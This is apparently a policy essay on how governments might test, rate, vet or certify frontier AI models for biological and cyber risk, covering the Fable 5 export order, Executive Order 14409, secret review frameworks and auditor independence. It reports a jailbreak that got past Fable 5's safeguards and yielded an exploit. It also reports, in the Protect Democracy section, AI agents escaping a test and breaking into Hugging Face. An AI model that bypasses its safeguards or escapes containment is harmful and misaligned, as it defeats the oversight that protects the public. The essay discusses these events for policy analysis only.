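In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for the missing power to block unsafe models. Sexton compares frontier models with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which the United States checks before they reach the public. Under the proposal, an independent evaluator would have to decide whether each new frontier model was safe to release before it went on sale, and a model that failed could not go on the market. CAISI could do the evaluations, or the government could license private auditors to do them.

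Sexton tries to soften the effects of an all-or-nothing decision. People who defend critical infrastructure would get a model before everyone else. Decisions to block a model would have time limits and be as reversible as possible, and evaluators would keep testing after release. Either version would need a stronger CAISI, with a budget of at least $100 million a year instead of the $15 million Sexton gives for 2026.

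Sexton acknowledges that direct government control could be too slow, because developers release models every few months and a regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision. A president could also use that control to block models for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Two proposals for scores

Two proposals from online forums come closer to an actual scale. In one, an independent researcher suggested a public report card on biotechnology and biosecurity that would start with ChatGPT and Claude and later add other models. The researcher thought it better to treat a dangerous capability as a matter of how much time, effort or money it takes than as something a model either has or lacks. This fits the idea of uplift, because a terrorist with enough time could find much of the same material in a library.

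Each model would get at least two scores, one for its technical ability in biology without interference from safeguards and one for how well its safeguards worked on subjects with few civilian uses. With separate scores, only the safeguard score has to change when someone finds a way around a model's safeguards, and readers can still see the model's underlying ability. The researcher considered ability the more important score because safeguards were so easy to get around.

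Most questions would deal with harmless relatives of dangerous organisms, so a leak would not give anyone a recipe. The researcher counted 89 pathogens on an international export control list and its warning list, and proposed writing about 100 example questions from which a language model would generate 10 to 100 times as many. People would then have to check up to 10,000 answers by hand.

The other proposal would give the job to government. A commenter who had spent eight months building tests of biological risk wanted Congress to commission a set of tests, some public and some classified, and to require every company doing business in the country to submit its models. Critics had told the commenter's team that its tests measured book knowledge, which language models are good at, and missed the practical skill that laboratory work requires. The commenter agreed but, unlike a government,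 could not afford to stage failed experiments, film them and see whether a model could work out what had gone wrong.

In this vision, a developer uploads its model through a web form and normally gets approval within minutes. That would be convenient, but such a short automatic test leaves little time for elicitation and would probably miss some of the model's abilities.

### Which designs rank models

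| Design | Who receives the results | Legal duty on developers | Does its own testing | Output | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | A coordinator in the US government | For some reports | No, though other agencies would | Warnings to defenders | None specified |
| Early-warning plan, Federation of American Scientists | BIS | Yes, above 10^26 operations | No, working groups check reports | Warnings to defenders | None specified |
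| Kolt and colleagues | One or more agencies, with a share for developers and experts | Left open | No | Shared safety information | Developers that share nothing receive nothing |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Yes | Yes, classified | Report to the developer, advice to Congress | No release without taking part, and at least $1 million a day |
| CAISI+, Federation of American Scientists | Commerce Department | Not yet | Yes | Warnings to the president | None yet |
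| Mandatory vetting, Sexton | CAISI or licensed auditors | Yes | Yes | Decision to clear or block | No release after a failed review |
| Biosecurity report card | The public | No | Yes | Separate scores for ability and safeguards | None |
| Government test battery | A government body | Yes | Yes | Approval or failure | Apparently, no access to the market |

None of these designs would rank models by uplift over the internet. The report card comes closest, since readers could rank its scores, but the scores would cover only biology and would not subtract what a person could find by searching. Mandatory vetting and the test battery would sort models into two groups. The Energy Department and CAISI+ would produce results that someone could rank, though neither design requires a ranking.

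This is probably deliberate. A defender needs to know what a new model can do, and a licensing office needs to know whether the model is acceptable. Neither gains much from knowing how the model's risk ranks against that of others. Comparison matters more when a government acts against one company and leaves its competitors alone, because the company will ask what makes its model worse.

### The Fable 5 directive

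That question arose in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards to make it suitable for the public. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, reportedly told the White House that people might be able to bypass those safeguards. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico's reporting, officials including the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

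On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States too, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone.

Sexton uses the episode as the main evidence for mandatory vetting, arguing that the order was issued without a systematic evaluation or any finding that Fable was riskier than other models. Lutnick's letter contained no such finding. It cited export laws and threatened penalties but gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

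Officials gave reporters reasons for the order, mostly about how Anthropic had behaved. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that one official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with weaknesses in the model. Another called the order a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, officials also seemed to resent that Anthropic had released Fable before the government had set up a clearinghouse that could have approved it, although the review was supposed to be voluntary. None of these explanations included a comparison of Fable with another model.

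In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. If that was right, the demonstration did not show that the jailbreak let users do anything they couldn't already do with other models on the market.

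Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but others agreed. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter arguing that several other models, including a Chinese one, had similar abilities. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who appeared to be the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report. She thought nothing the researchers had done should have led to an export control.

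Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* later reported that the model had in one case also produced an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. This makes the finding look slightly worse than it did in Anthropic's first statement. Anthropic maintained that even the exploit revealed no ability unique to Mythos.

On the public evidence, Sexton is right that the order rested on no comparative finding. Officials may have had a classified one, though nobody has reported one. They may also have been asking a different question from Anthropic's. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government feared a jailbreak could give Fable the abilities of Mythos. A demonstration with minor flaws neither confirms that fear nor rules it out. Settling the matter would require comparing what skilled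 attackers could get from Fable and from GPT-5.5 after defeating each model's safeguards.

Anthropic did have evidence on how hard the first step would be. The US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of existing models, but its statement gave no measured comparison. Sexton's evidence is no better. The memo says that GPT-5.5 has similar capabilities to Fable, citing an article on which of the two is better at coding.

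The suspicion of unequal treatment is also hard to settle. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market throughout, but the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners, and OpenAI did so. Anthropic had also received a request before it received an order.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Sexton is only partly right that the administration neither explained this decision nor said what had changed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), citing Reuters, quotes a letter in which Lutnick listed Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic described the technical change, a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's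 Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, but gave no standard that another company could try to meet.

The episode is fairly strong support for a central recipient. Amazon's researchers were what O'Brien and colleagues call finders. Their finding went through a chief executive to the White House, where senior officials had about a day to judge a technical claim. A coordinator could have sent it straight to people able to repeat the test. CAISI evidently could do the work, since it had assessed two sets of safeguards by the end of June. If it had already tested the leading models in the same way, it could also have told officials within days whether Fable stood out.

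It is less clear that a ranking would have changed the decision. The government had taken part in testing the model before launch, but the officials Amazon alerted had not been involved, according to Sexton. Their complaints about Anthropic's conduct would have been the same wherever the model ranked. A pre-launch score would also have depended on the safeguards working, which Amazon's report called into question. To be useful that week, the body would have had to retest the model at once, and the law would have had to require officials to wait for the result or follow it. Mandatory vetting comes closest to this, because it would tie the power to block a model to an evaluation.

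Even Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. Its statement called for a legal process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". In MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepted that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but wanted clear rules to protect such decisions from political favouritism. OpenAI was warier, and said that government control over who gets access should not become the long-term default.

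Meanwhile, Jacobs reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic already trains its filters to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless. The shared scale could help officials tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. But it would grade jailbreaks rather than models, and two of the companies writing it, Amazon and Anthropic, were on opposite sides of the dispute over Fable.

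## The case for classified assessment by security agencies

People who favour classified assessment want security agencies to test models for dangerous abilities and share the detailed results only with developers and the people who have to defend against attacks. Only one outside expert seems to have read the Amazon report that led to the Fable 5 order, and supporters of classified assessment would see little wrong with that.

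They argue in part that red-team results are themselves information hazards. A full report on the imaginary Model A would have to describe its laboratory task and include the questions that drew out the most useful answers. Even a bare list of tests would show which steps in making a weapon the government considers hardest. Secrecy also stops developers from training their models on the test.

The agencies also know things that other testers don't. A tester can measure uplift for a novice with volunteers and an internet connection, but measuring it for a skilled attacker requires knowing what skilled attackers can already do, and much of that is secret. Suppose a model finds a flaw in some widely used software. If a foreign intelligence service has been exploiting the flaw for years, the model gives that service nothing new. An agency that watches foreign hackers may know this, while a university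 laboratory almost certainly won't. This is probably the best argument for classified assessment, though it applies much better to cyberattacks than to novices attempting biology.

Another concern is that attackers would use a public ranking to choose a model. They can already read the capability scores that developers advertise and try the models themselves. They would learn most from a ranking that exposed weak safeguards on a model with a good reputation. This concern justifies keeping particular weaknesses secret, at least until someone fixes them. It is a weaker reason to withhold every comparison, since customers and lawmakers would also learn from a ranking.

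### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The United States adopted a version of this approach on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test and a voluntary system for early access to models.

The Treasury Secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, are jointly responsible for developing the classified test, a "benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the NSA director decides which models meet that definition and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.

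The order isn't entirely clear about whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides which models cross it. Tech Policy Press reads it as giving the director the final say on each model, which seems right, since the order names nobody else for that job. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this puts the decision with an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. NIST's director consults on the system's design, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

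Early access works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". Access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

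The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the government may see a model well over a month before the public does. Developers can decline to take part. The order sets no penalty for refusing and rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers still can't opt out of NSA oversight, because the agency is to assess models' cyber capabilities regardless. Without a developer's help, though, the NSA might have to wait until a model is on sale.

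Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The order creates much less than the proposed central body. It sorts models into covered and not covered, based only on cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping people grow viruses would not be covered. It also does not score countermeasures or compare what a model lets someone do with what they could already do using the internet.

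### A framework that only companies have seen

In early August an administration official said the voluntary framework was final but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). White House staff went through it with companies on 4 August. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the government did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

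Some of the public uncertainty concerns basic facts, such as whether the US framework for testing AI models' hacking ability is finished. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as finished, but Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the companies had met to review the "current draft". Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

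The Daily Signal also reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. Early access would matter most for these models because no one can withdraw them after release.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". He seems right about most of the procedure, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing how a company applies, how long a review takes or whether the company can appeal.

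Secret rules do disadvantage the companies that can't read them. The Next Web reported that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest laboratories, because the government had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that led the letter, compares AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison is good, but it also lends some support to confidential assessment. American bank supervisors publish their rating criteria but keep each bank's rating confidential. An AI body could do the same. This would address the complaint about hidden rules but still leave the public without a ranking.

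Officials also extended secrecy beyond the classified test in June, when they told CAISI to halt its public model reports. The order doesn't require this, and even allows agencies to share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Officials may have feared that CAISI's reports would reveal the classified threshold, but that would hardly explain halting reports on subjects other than hacking.

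### Who would check the NSA

If the NSA set the threshold too high or tested a model badly, few people outside the agency could find out. This is the main objection in Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, which Liu argues leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch mistakes.

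Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate some federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term agreements. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as officials do in the government's programme for approving cloud services.

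An extra assessor would take time and money, but Liu argues that this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The centres also don't depend on AI developers for funding, so they have no stake in whether a particular model counts as covered.

The assessing centres are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and is already a major customer. A centre could probably still tell the NSA that a test was faulty, the kind of error that worries Liu most. It might find it harder to say that the threshold was in the wrong place, particularly under political pressure.

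The NSA also has a conflict of interest that assessors wouldn't remove. It protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds many unknown flaws in such systems is a danger to the country but a valuable tool for the agency, which might prefer that few people know how good the model is.

The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that wants early access can't tell whether it qualifies. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The partners' names could still stay secret. A fair reason for secrecy is that a spy who wanted an unreleased model would otherwise know whose computers to attack.

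### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

A court may have to decide how much of this system the government can hide. On 7 August 2026 the Protect Democracy Project requested records under the Freedom of Information Act from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that issued the Fable order. It sued all four in federal court in Washington on 1 September.

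Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the agencies unlawfully failed to speed up the request or produce the records. It argues more broadly that the White House has built a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Congress can't oversee rules it hasn't seen, and companies the government leaves out can't find out why. The group wants the framework's text, the names of its participants and the terms on which they take part. It does not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold, so it could win without exposing any test questions.

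The complaint also contrasts the government's silence with the reports published after OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did. Protect Democracy argues that outside researchers now can't tell whether the government's framework tests for the same failure.

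This is useful evidence that a company can describe a serious failure in detail soon after it happens. It is weaker evidence about red-team results in general, because an attacker would gain less from an account of how agents escaped than from a working jailbreak.

In September the group narrowed its request to four categories of records, and the government replied by letter on 30 October. The letter's index listed 30 records totalling 60 pages, and the government withheld all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

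| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

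The first row is hard to reconcile with what officials said earlier. According to the complaint, a White House official acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified, but added that this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, and the October letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the framework after August, or the White House official may have spoken imprecisely.

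The draft order is the only record the government identified as covering the framework's legal authority, so the public still has no statement of which law the framework rests on.

The messages show that officials were clearing trusted partners more than a month before the framework was finished. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office, so developers' existing customers seem to have had the best chance of early access.

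Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November. If the government wins, it will have shown that the law allows this much secrecy, but not that security requires it.

### What the government could publish

A government can protect dangerous details without hiding the whole result. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed reporting tiers for biological evaluations, in which the amount of detail in a report depends on who will read it. The table applies that principle to Model A, but its divisions are illustrative and not the Forum's own.

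| Readers | What they would receive about Model A |
|---|---|
| The public | The field and date of the test, the model version, the baseline, the number of volunteers, and a band for uplift with and without countermeasures |
| Other developers and vetted researchers | Exact success rates, hours of elicitation, the general kind of task, and which type of countermeasure failed |
| Cleared officials and Model A's developer | Prompts, transcripts, the full task, and the steps where the model helped most |

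The public row would let readers answer many of the questions that 1a3orn and Epoch AI couldn't answer from developers' reports, without helping anyone make a virus.

Suppose the body calls uplift low if fewer than 5 extra novices in 100 succeed, medium from 5 to 20, and high above that. Model A's uplift is high with its countermeasures off (30 extra) and medium with them on (6 extra). Bands hide small differences that an attacker might use to choose between models, though often the test couldn't establish those differences. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the figure of 6 is about plus or minus 9, so the true figure could be zero or as high as 15. An exact score would look more precise than it was, and even the "medium" label would need a warning beside it.

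Bands also have drawbacks. Two models with 6 and 19 extra successes would get the same label, and a developer with a borderline result would have a strong reason to ask for another test.

Delaying publication is most useful when somebody can fix the problem. Once Anthropic's new filter was blocking the technique Amazon had found, publishing a general description of it became much safer. Software researchers often give a maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. An AI body could set a similar limit, and it would need one because a delay with no end date can easily become permanent, as CAISI's pause may.

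Delaying publication does little to make biological findings safer to release, because a recipe that is dangerous today will probably still be dangerous in a year. The body would have to keep the details of such findings in a restricted annex indefinitely and publish only a summary.

Readers of a summary need a way to know how much the annex contains. California already requires developers to explain what kind of information they have redacted and why. The index in the Protect Democracy case similarly lists the date and length of each withheld government record and the reason for withholding it. A testing body could publish a similar list of every evaluation it withheld. Outsiders would then know, for example, that the government had tested a certain model for biological risks in March and kept the results secret, and Congress would know which file to request.

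The NSA could use the same methods. It could publish the procedure, how many models it had assessed and how many it had designated as covered, while keeping the questions and the threshold classified. Naming the covered models would tell attackers a little more, although they could probably guess most of them by looking at the newest and most capable models.

### The danger of a single archive

A central body would hold the information it was trying to keep from attackers. If it collected complete red-team files, a thief could get working jailbreaks for every leading model at once, along with transcripts showing what each model was best at.

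The government already faces a version of this problem with software flaws. Executive Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse to collect reports of flaws and coordinate repairs, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. According to Faegre Drinker, commentators have warned that a single platform for these reports could become a target. They also doubt that the centre handling the reports could cope with the number of flaws AI can find.

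Intelligence agencies can also lose secrets. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA. A month later, the WannaCry attack used one of them to lock computers around the world.

Developers already hold their own red-team files, so attackers have several targets even without a government archive. An archive would add a richer target, though how much richer depends on what the body keeps. To compare models, the body needs scores, test conditions and enough samples to check them, but not a permanent copy of every prompt. Developers could store the raw files, let officials inspect them on site, and give the body a digital fingerprint of each file to reveal any later change.

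That arrangement would make investigations slower, and a developer could still lose a file or leave something out of it at the start. For most cyber findings, the body could instead limit how long the risk lasts by holding the details only until the flaw is repaired and then deleting them. Biological findings have no equivalent repair date, so the body should keep as few of those transcripts as possible. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different results to different agencies, which would also limit the damage from one theft but create more places to defend.

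Companies also need legal protection before they will share this material. According to the complaint, GOLD EAGLE depends on liability protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which were due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them. A senior official said at the launch that without an extension the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

A stolen copy of a model would be worse than a stolen report, because a developer can block a leaked jailbreak but can't take back a model's parameters. Officials should therefore use the model on the developer's computers when a test allows it.

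## The case against a single government rater

If one body gave every model its official rating, a mistake in its method would affect all the ratings, and outsiders might have no second result to check them against. Some critics would therefore divide the work among many independent evaluators. Others want no government rating at all, because they doubt that anyone can certify a general-purpose model or because they don't trust officials with the power.

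### An auditor chosen by lottery

Different testers know different things. Outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Fable episode fits this, because the report that led to the export order came from Amazon's researchers, not from the testers who had examined the model before launch.

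The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, sets out a way to organise such evaluators. At present a developer that wants an outside audit hires the auditor itself, so it can pick one whose methods will flatter its product. The memo asks Congress to create a nonprofit clearinghouse that would stand between the two:

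1. CAISI approves standards for the tests and for the auditors.
2. The clearinghouse accredits auditors that meet the standards.
3. A developer requests an audit and pays a fee, which depends on its size and on how thorough an audit it wants.
4. The clearinghouse assigns an accredited auditor by lottery, by rota or by some other method that leaves nobody any discretion.
5. When the work is complete, the clearinghouse pays the auditor from the pooled fees.

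Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to agency testing because they think recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, will erode agencies' independence and expertise. Their closest model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that inspects the firms auditing public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the PCAOB's rules and budget.

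CAISI would play the SEC's role, although by the memo's own account it lacks the SEC's tradition of independent oversight. The plan is for an independent digital regulator to take over eventually. But a new regulator might face the same legal limits as existing agencies, so the plan doesn't fully avoid the problem it starts from.

Developers could also ignore the clearinghouse. The main incentive to take part is that the government would require an audit for sales to federal agencies, which matters little to a developer with few government customers.

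The clearinghouse would do part of the proposed central body's first task by collecting audit results in one place. The memo is unclear about how much the public would see. It describes a public repository of redacted audit results, but its list of the clearinghouse's functions mentions only "aggregate anonymized results". Readers might be able to compare two models using the repository, but not using anonymous totals.

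### A government that keeps the final decision

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which helped lead the letter against the secret White House framework, would rely less on private auditors. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes mandatory examinations for developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

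Examiners would check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, and whether that framework meets federal minimum standards. Private auditors could help only with the first check. Their role would grow in three phases:

- **Phase one:** Government examiners do everything, because ARI sees no healthy market of private auditors yet.
- **Phase two:** The developer also picks an accredited private auditor for each area of risk, and the government continues its own examination.
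- **Phase three:** The developer picks one private auditor for each area, and the government assigns another.

The five areas are biological, nuclear and other weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. An area moves to private auditors only after the regulator certifies that enough of them are accredited, which may never happen.

ARI expects the government to run short of capacity before it runs short of skill. Examining five developers in five areas would take 25 examinations per cycle, or 50 if two examiners assessed each developer in each area. Even in the last phase, the government would carry out some examinations itself so that it could still check the auditors' work, and only the government would impose penalties.

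This leaves the government to judge whether a developer has done enough. An examiner would check whether a developer meets the minimum, not whether its model is more dangerous than a competitor's, so the government would not be the kind of rater the central proposal describes.

### University testers and the California laws

In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) calls for testers who are independent of both the industry and the intelligence agencies. She proposes a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits that would test models before and after release and publish their methods and results. The institutes would also look at privacy and the reliability of information, which national security testers tend to leave out.

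Government and philanthropy would fund the institutes, partly by redirecting existing technology subsidies. The sums could be large, since Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Even METR, the nonprofit she offers as an example, receives computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. She doesn't explain how the institutes would get access to a model if its developer refused.

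California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside audits in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. The bills' sponsors had agreed in June to make them work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

SB 813 lets a state agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements. It defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit could find that a company has a working process for testing biological risk, but not measure how much the company's model helps a novice.

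An earlier version came closer to grading. It would have created a state commission to write both minimum standards and "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, would require auditors to enrol, pay a fee and describe their protocols before carrying out any audit that state law requires. Registration makes it easier to identify a bad auditor, but the two laws appear to leave each company free to choose and pay its own auditor.

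| Plan | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Can a developer decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, by lottery or rota | Developers, into a shared fund | Yes |
| ARI, phase one | Government examiners do all the work | Government | No |
| ARI, phase two | The developer, alongside government examiners | Government, and developers through a regulator's fund | No |
| ARI, phase three | The developer picks one, the government assigns one | Developers, through the regulator's fund | No |
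| University and nonprofit network | Not specified | Government and philanthropy | Not specified |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Apparently the developer | Apparently the developer | Yes, unless another state law requires an audit |

One drawback of using many independent evaluators is that their results may not be comparable. If one evaluator tests Model A on one laboratory task and another tests Model B on a different task, nobody can say which model helps novices more. Someone would still have to set a common task and baseline. CAISI could do that under the clearinghouse plan, but then a mistake in CAISI's standard would spread to every evaluator.

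### The lesson of the credit rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. An agency that gave low grades risked losing the next job to a more generous competitor, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed. The Federation of American Scientists sees much the same arrangement spreading in AI auditing.

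A developer that chooses which evaluations to publish can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose Model A's true residual uplift is 6 in 100, and its developer hires three evaluators. Each compares 100 novices who use the model with 100 who don't. Chance alone will typically shift each result by four or five points. If the developer publishes only the lowest of the three results, it will report an uplift of about 2 on average, which would move Model A from the medium band to the low one.

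Choosing auditors by lottery would stop developers from picking a lenient firm, but a developer could still request several audits and publicise only the best result. The clearinghouse would therefore also have to disclose how many audits each developer had requested.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told the SEC to study a similar remedy for credit ratings, in which a board would assign agencies to rate complex securities. The SEC had to adopt this system unless it found something better. It studied the idea and declined to create the board, so there is no evidence from the credit rating market on whether assigning raters works.

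Paying auditors from a pool means no auditor's fee depends on pleasing a particular developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also proposes a pooled fund, with clear rules on who qualifies as an independent assessor, but warns that funding alone isn't enough. In a voluntary system, developers that found the auditors too strict could all stop paying into the pool, so every auditor would have some reason to go easy on them.

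ARI's plan would prevent this by making the examinations compulsory. It would also limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from one developer, rotate auditors, and restrict staff moves between auditors and developers. A large difference between two examinations would trigger a review. If the examiners were measuring uplift, the review would have to allow for chance, since two honestly run tests of Model A with 100 people in each group could easily differ by 10 points.

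Another remedy is to let people sue auditors for careless work. ARI would protect auditors from lawsuits only while government examiners were doing the same checks, and would reduce the protection as the auditors took over. Passing an examination would not give a developer immunity.

That last point differs sharply from an idea circulating a year earlier. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described how the nonprofit Fathom, which was already backing SB 813, was campaigning for voluntary testing panels. Companies that proved they followed safety standards would get some legal immunity. If a pass brings immunity, a lenient evaluator becomes much more valuable to a developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

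The body that oversees the auditors also needs oversight. Both the clearinghouse and ARI's plan borrow from the PCAOB, whose inspectors reported far fewer deficiencies at the four largest accounting firms in 2025 than in 2024. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the odds that chance explains the overall improvement are about 1 in 14,000. The totals can't show whether the firms did better audits or the inspectors changed their methods or became more lenient. ARI's requirement that the government keep doing some examinations itself is probably the best protection against this, because officials could compare their own results with the auditors'.

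The objection is serious, but it applies mainly when the developer chooses and pays the tester. A government tester has different reasons to be lenient, such as wanting voluntary access to a developer's next model.

### Whether anyone can certify a general-purpose model

In May 2026, after press reports that the White House was considering reviewing AI models before release, several free-market think tanks argued against government approval. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, rejected the comparison with drug approval.

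Lyons distinguishes risk, where people can estimate how likely each outcome is, from uncertainty, where they don't know all the possible outcomes. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so its risks are bounded and trials can measure them, but the range of requests and uses for a language model is almost endless. Developers with full access to their own models still can't predict or eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models produce as if they were fact. Lyons doubts that a government programme could do better and thinks a certificate would at most provide "a false sense of security".

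Many evaluators would accept much of this. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Garcia and Siegel Singh similarly say that an audit doesn't guarantee a model is safe.

But a comparative rating is a much smaller claim than a certificate. A rater could report that Model A helped more novices than another model did on the same task in the same month, which can be true even if nobody knows everything either model might do. Tests are also better at showing that a dangerous ability exists than at showing that it doesn't. If 30 extra novices in 100 succeed with Model A, it has that ability, whatever else remains unknown about it. A low score deserves less confidence, because better elicitation might raise it.

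The US government crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, without claiming to have tested every possible accident. *21st Century NCAP Recommendations 2.0*, from a carmakers' group called the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, calls the programme an effective "non-regulatory way" to promote safer designs. A car with few stars can still be sold if it meets the separate legal standards. A danger rating for AI models could likewise inform buyers and officials without deciding whether a company may release its model.

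Ratings can also stop being informative. The Center for Auto Safety (2021) told Congress that almost 100% of new American vehicles received top ratings. An AI scale would need regular revision to avoid this, and every revision would make it harder to compare new models with old ones.

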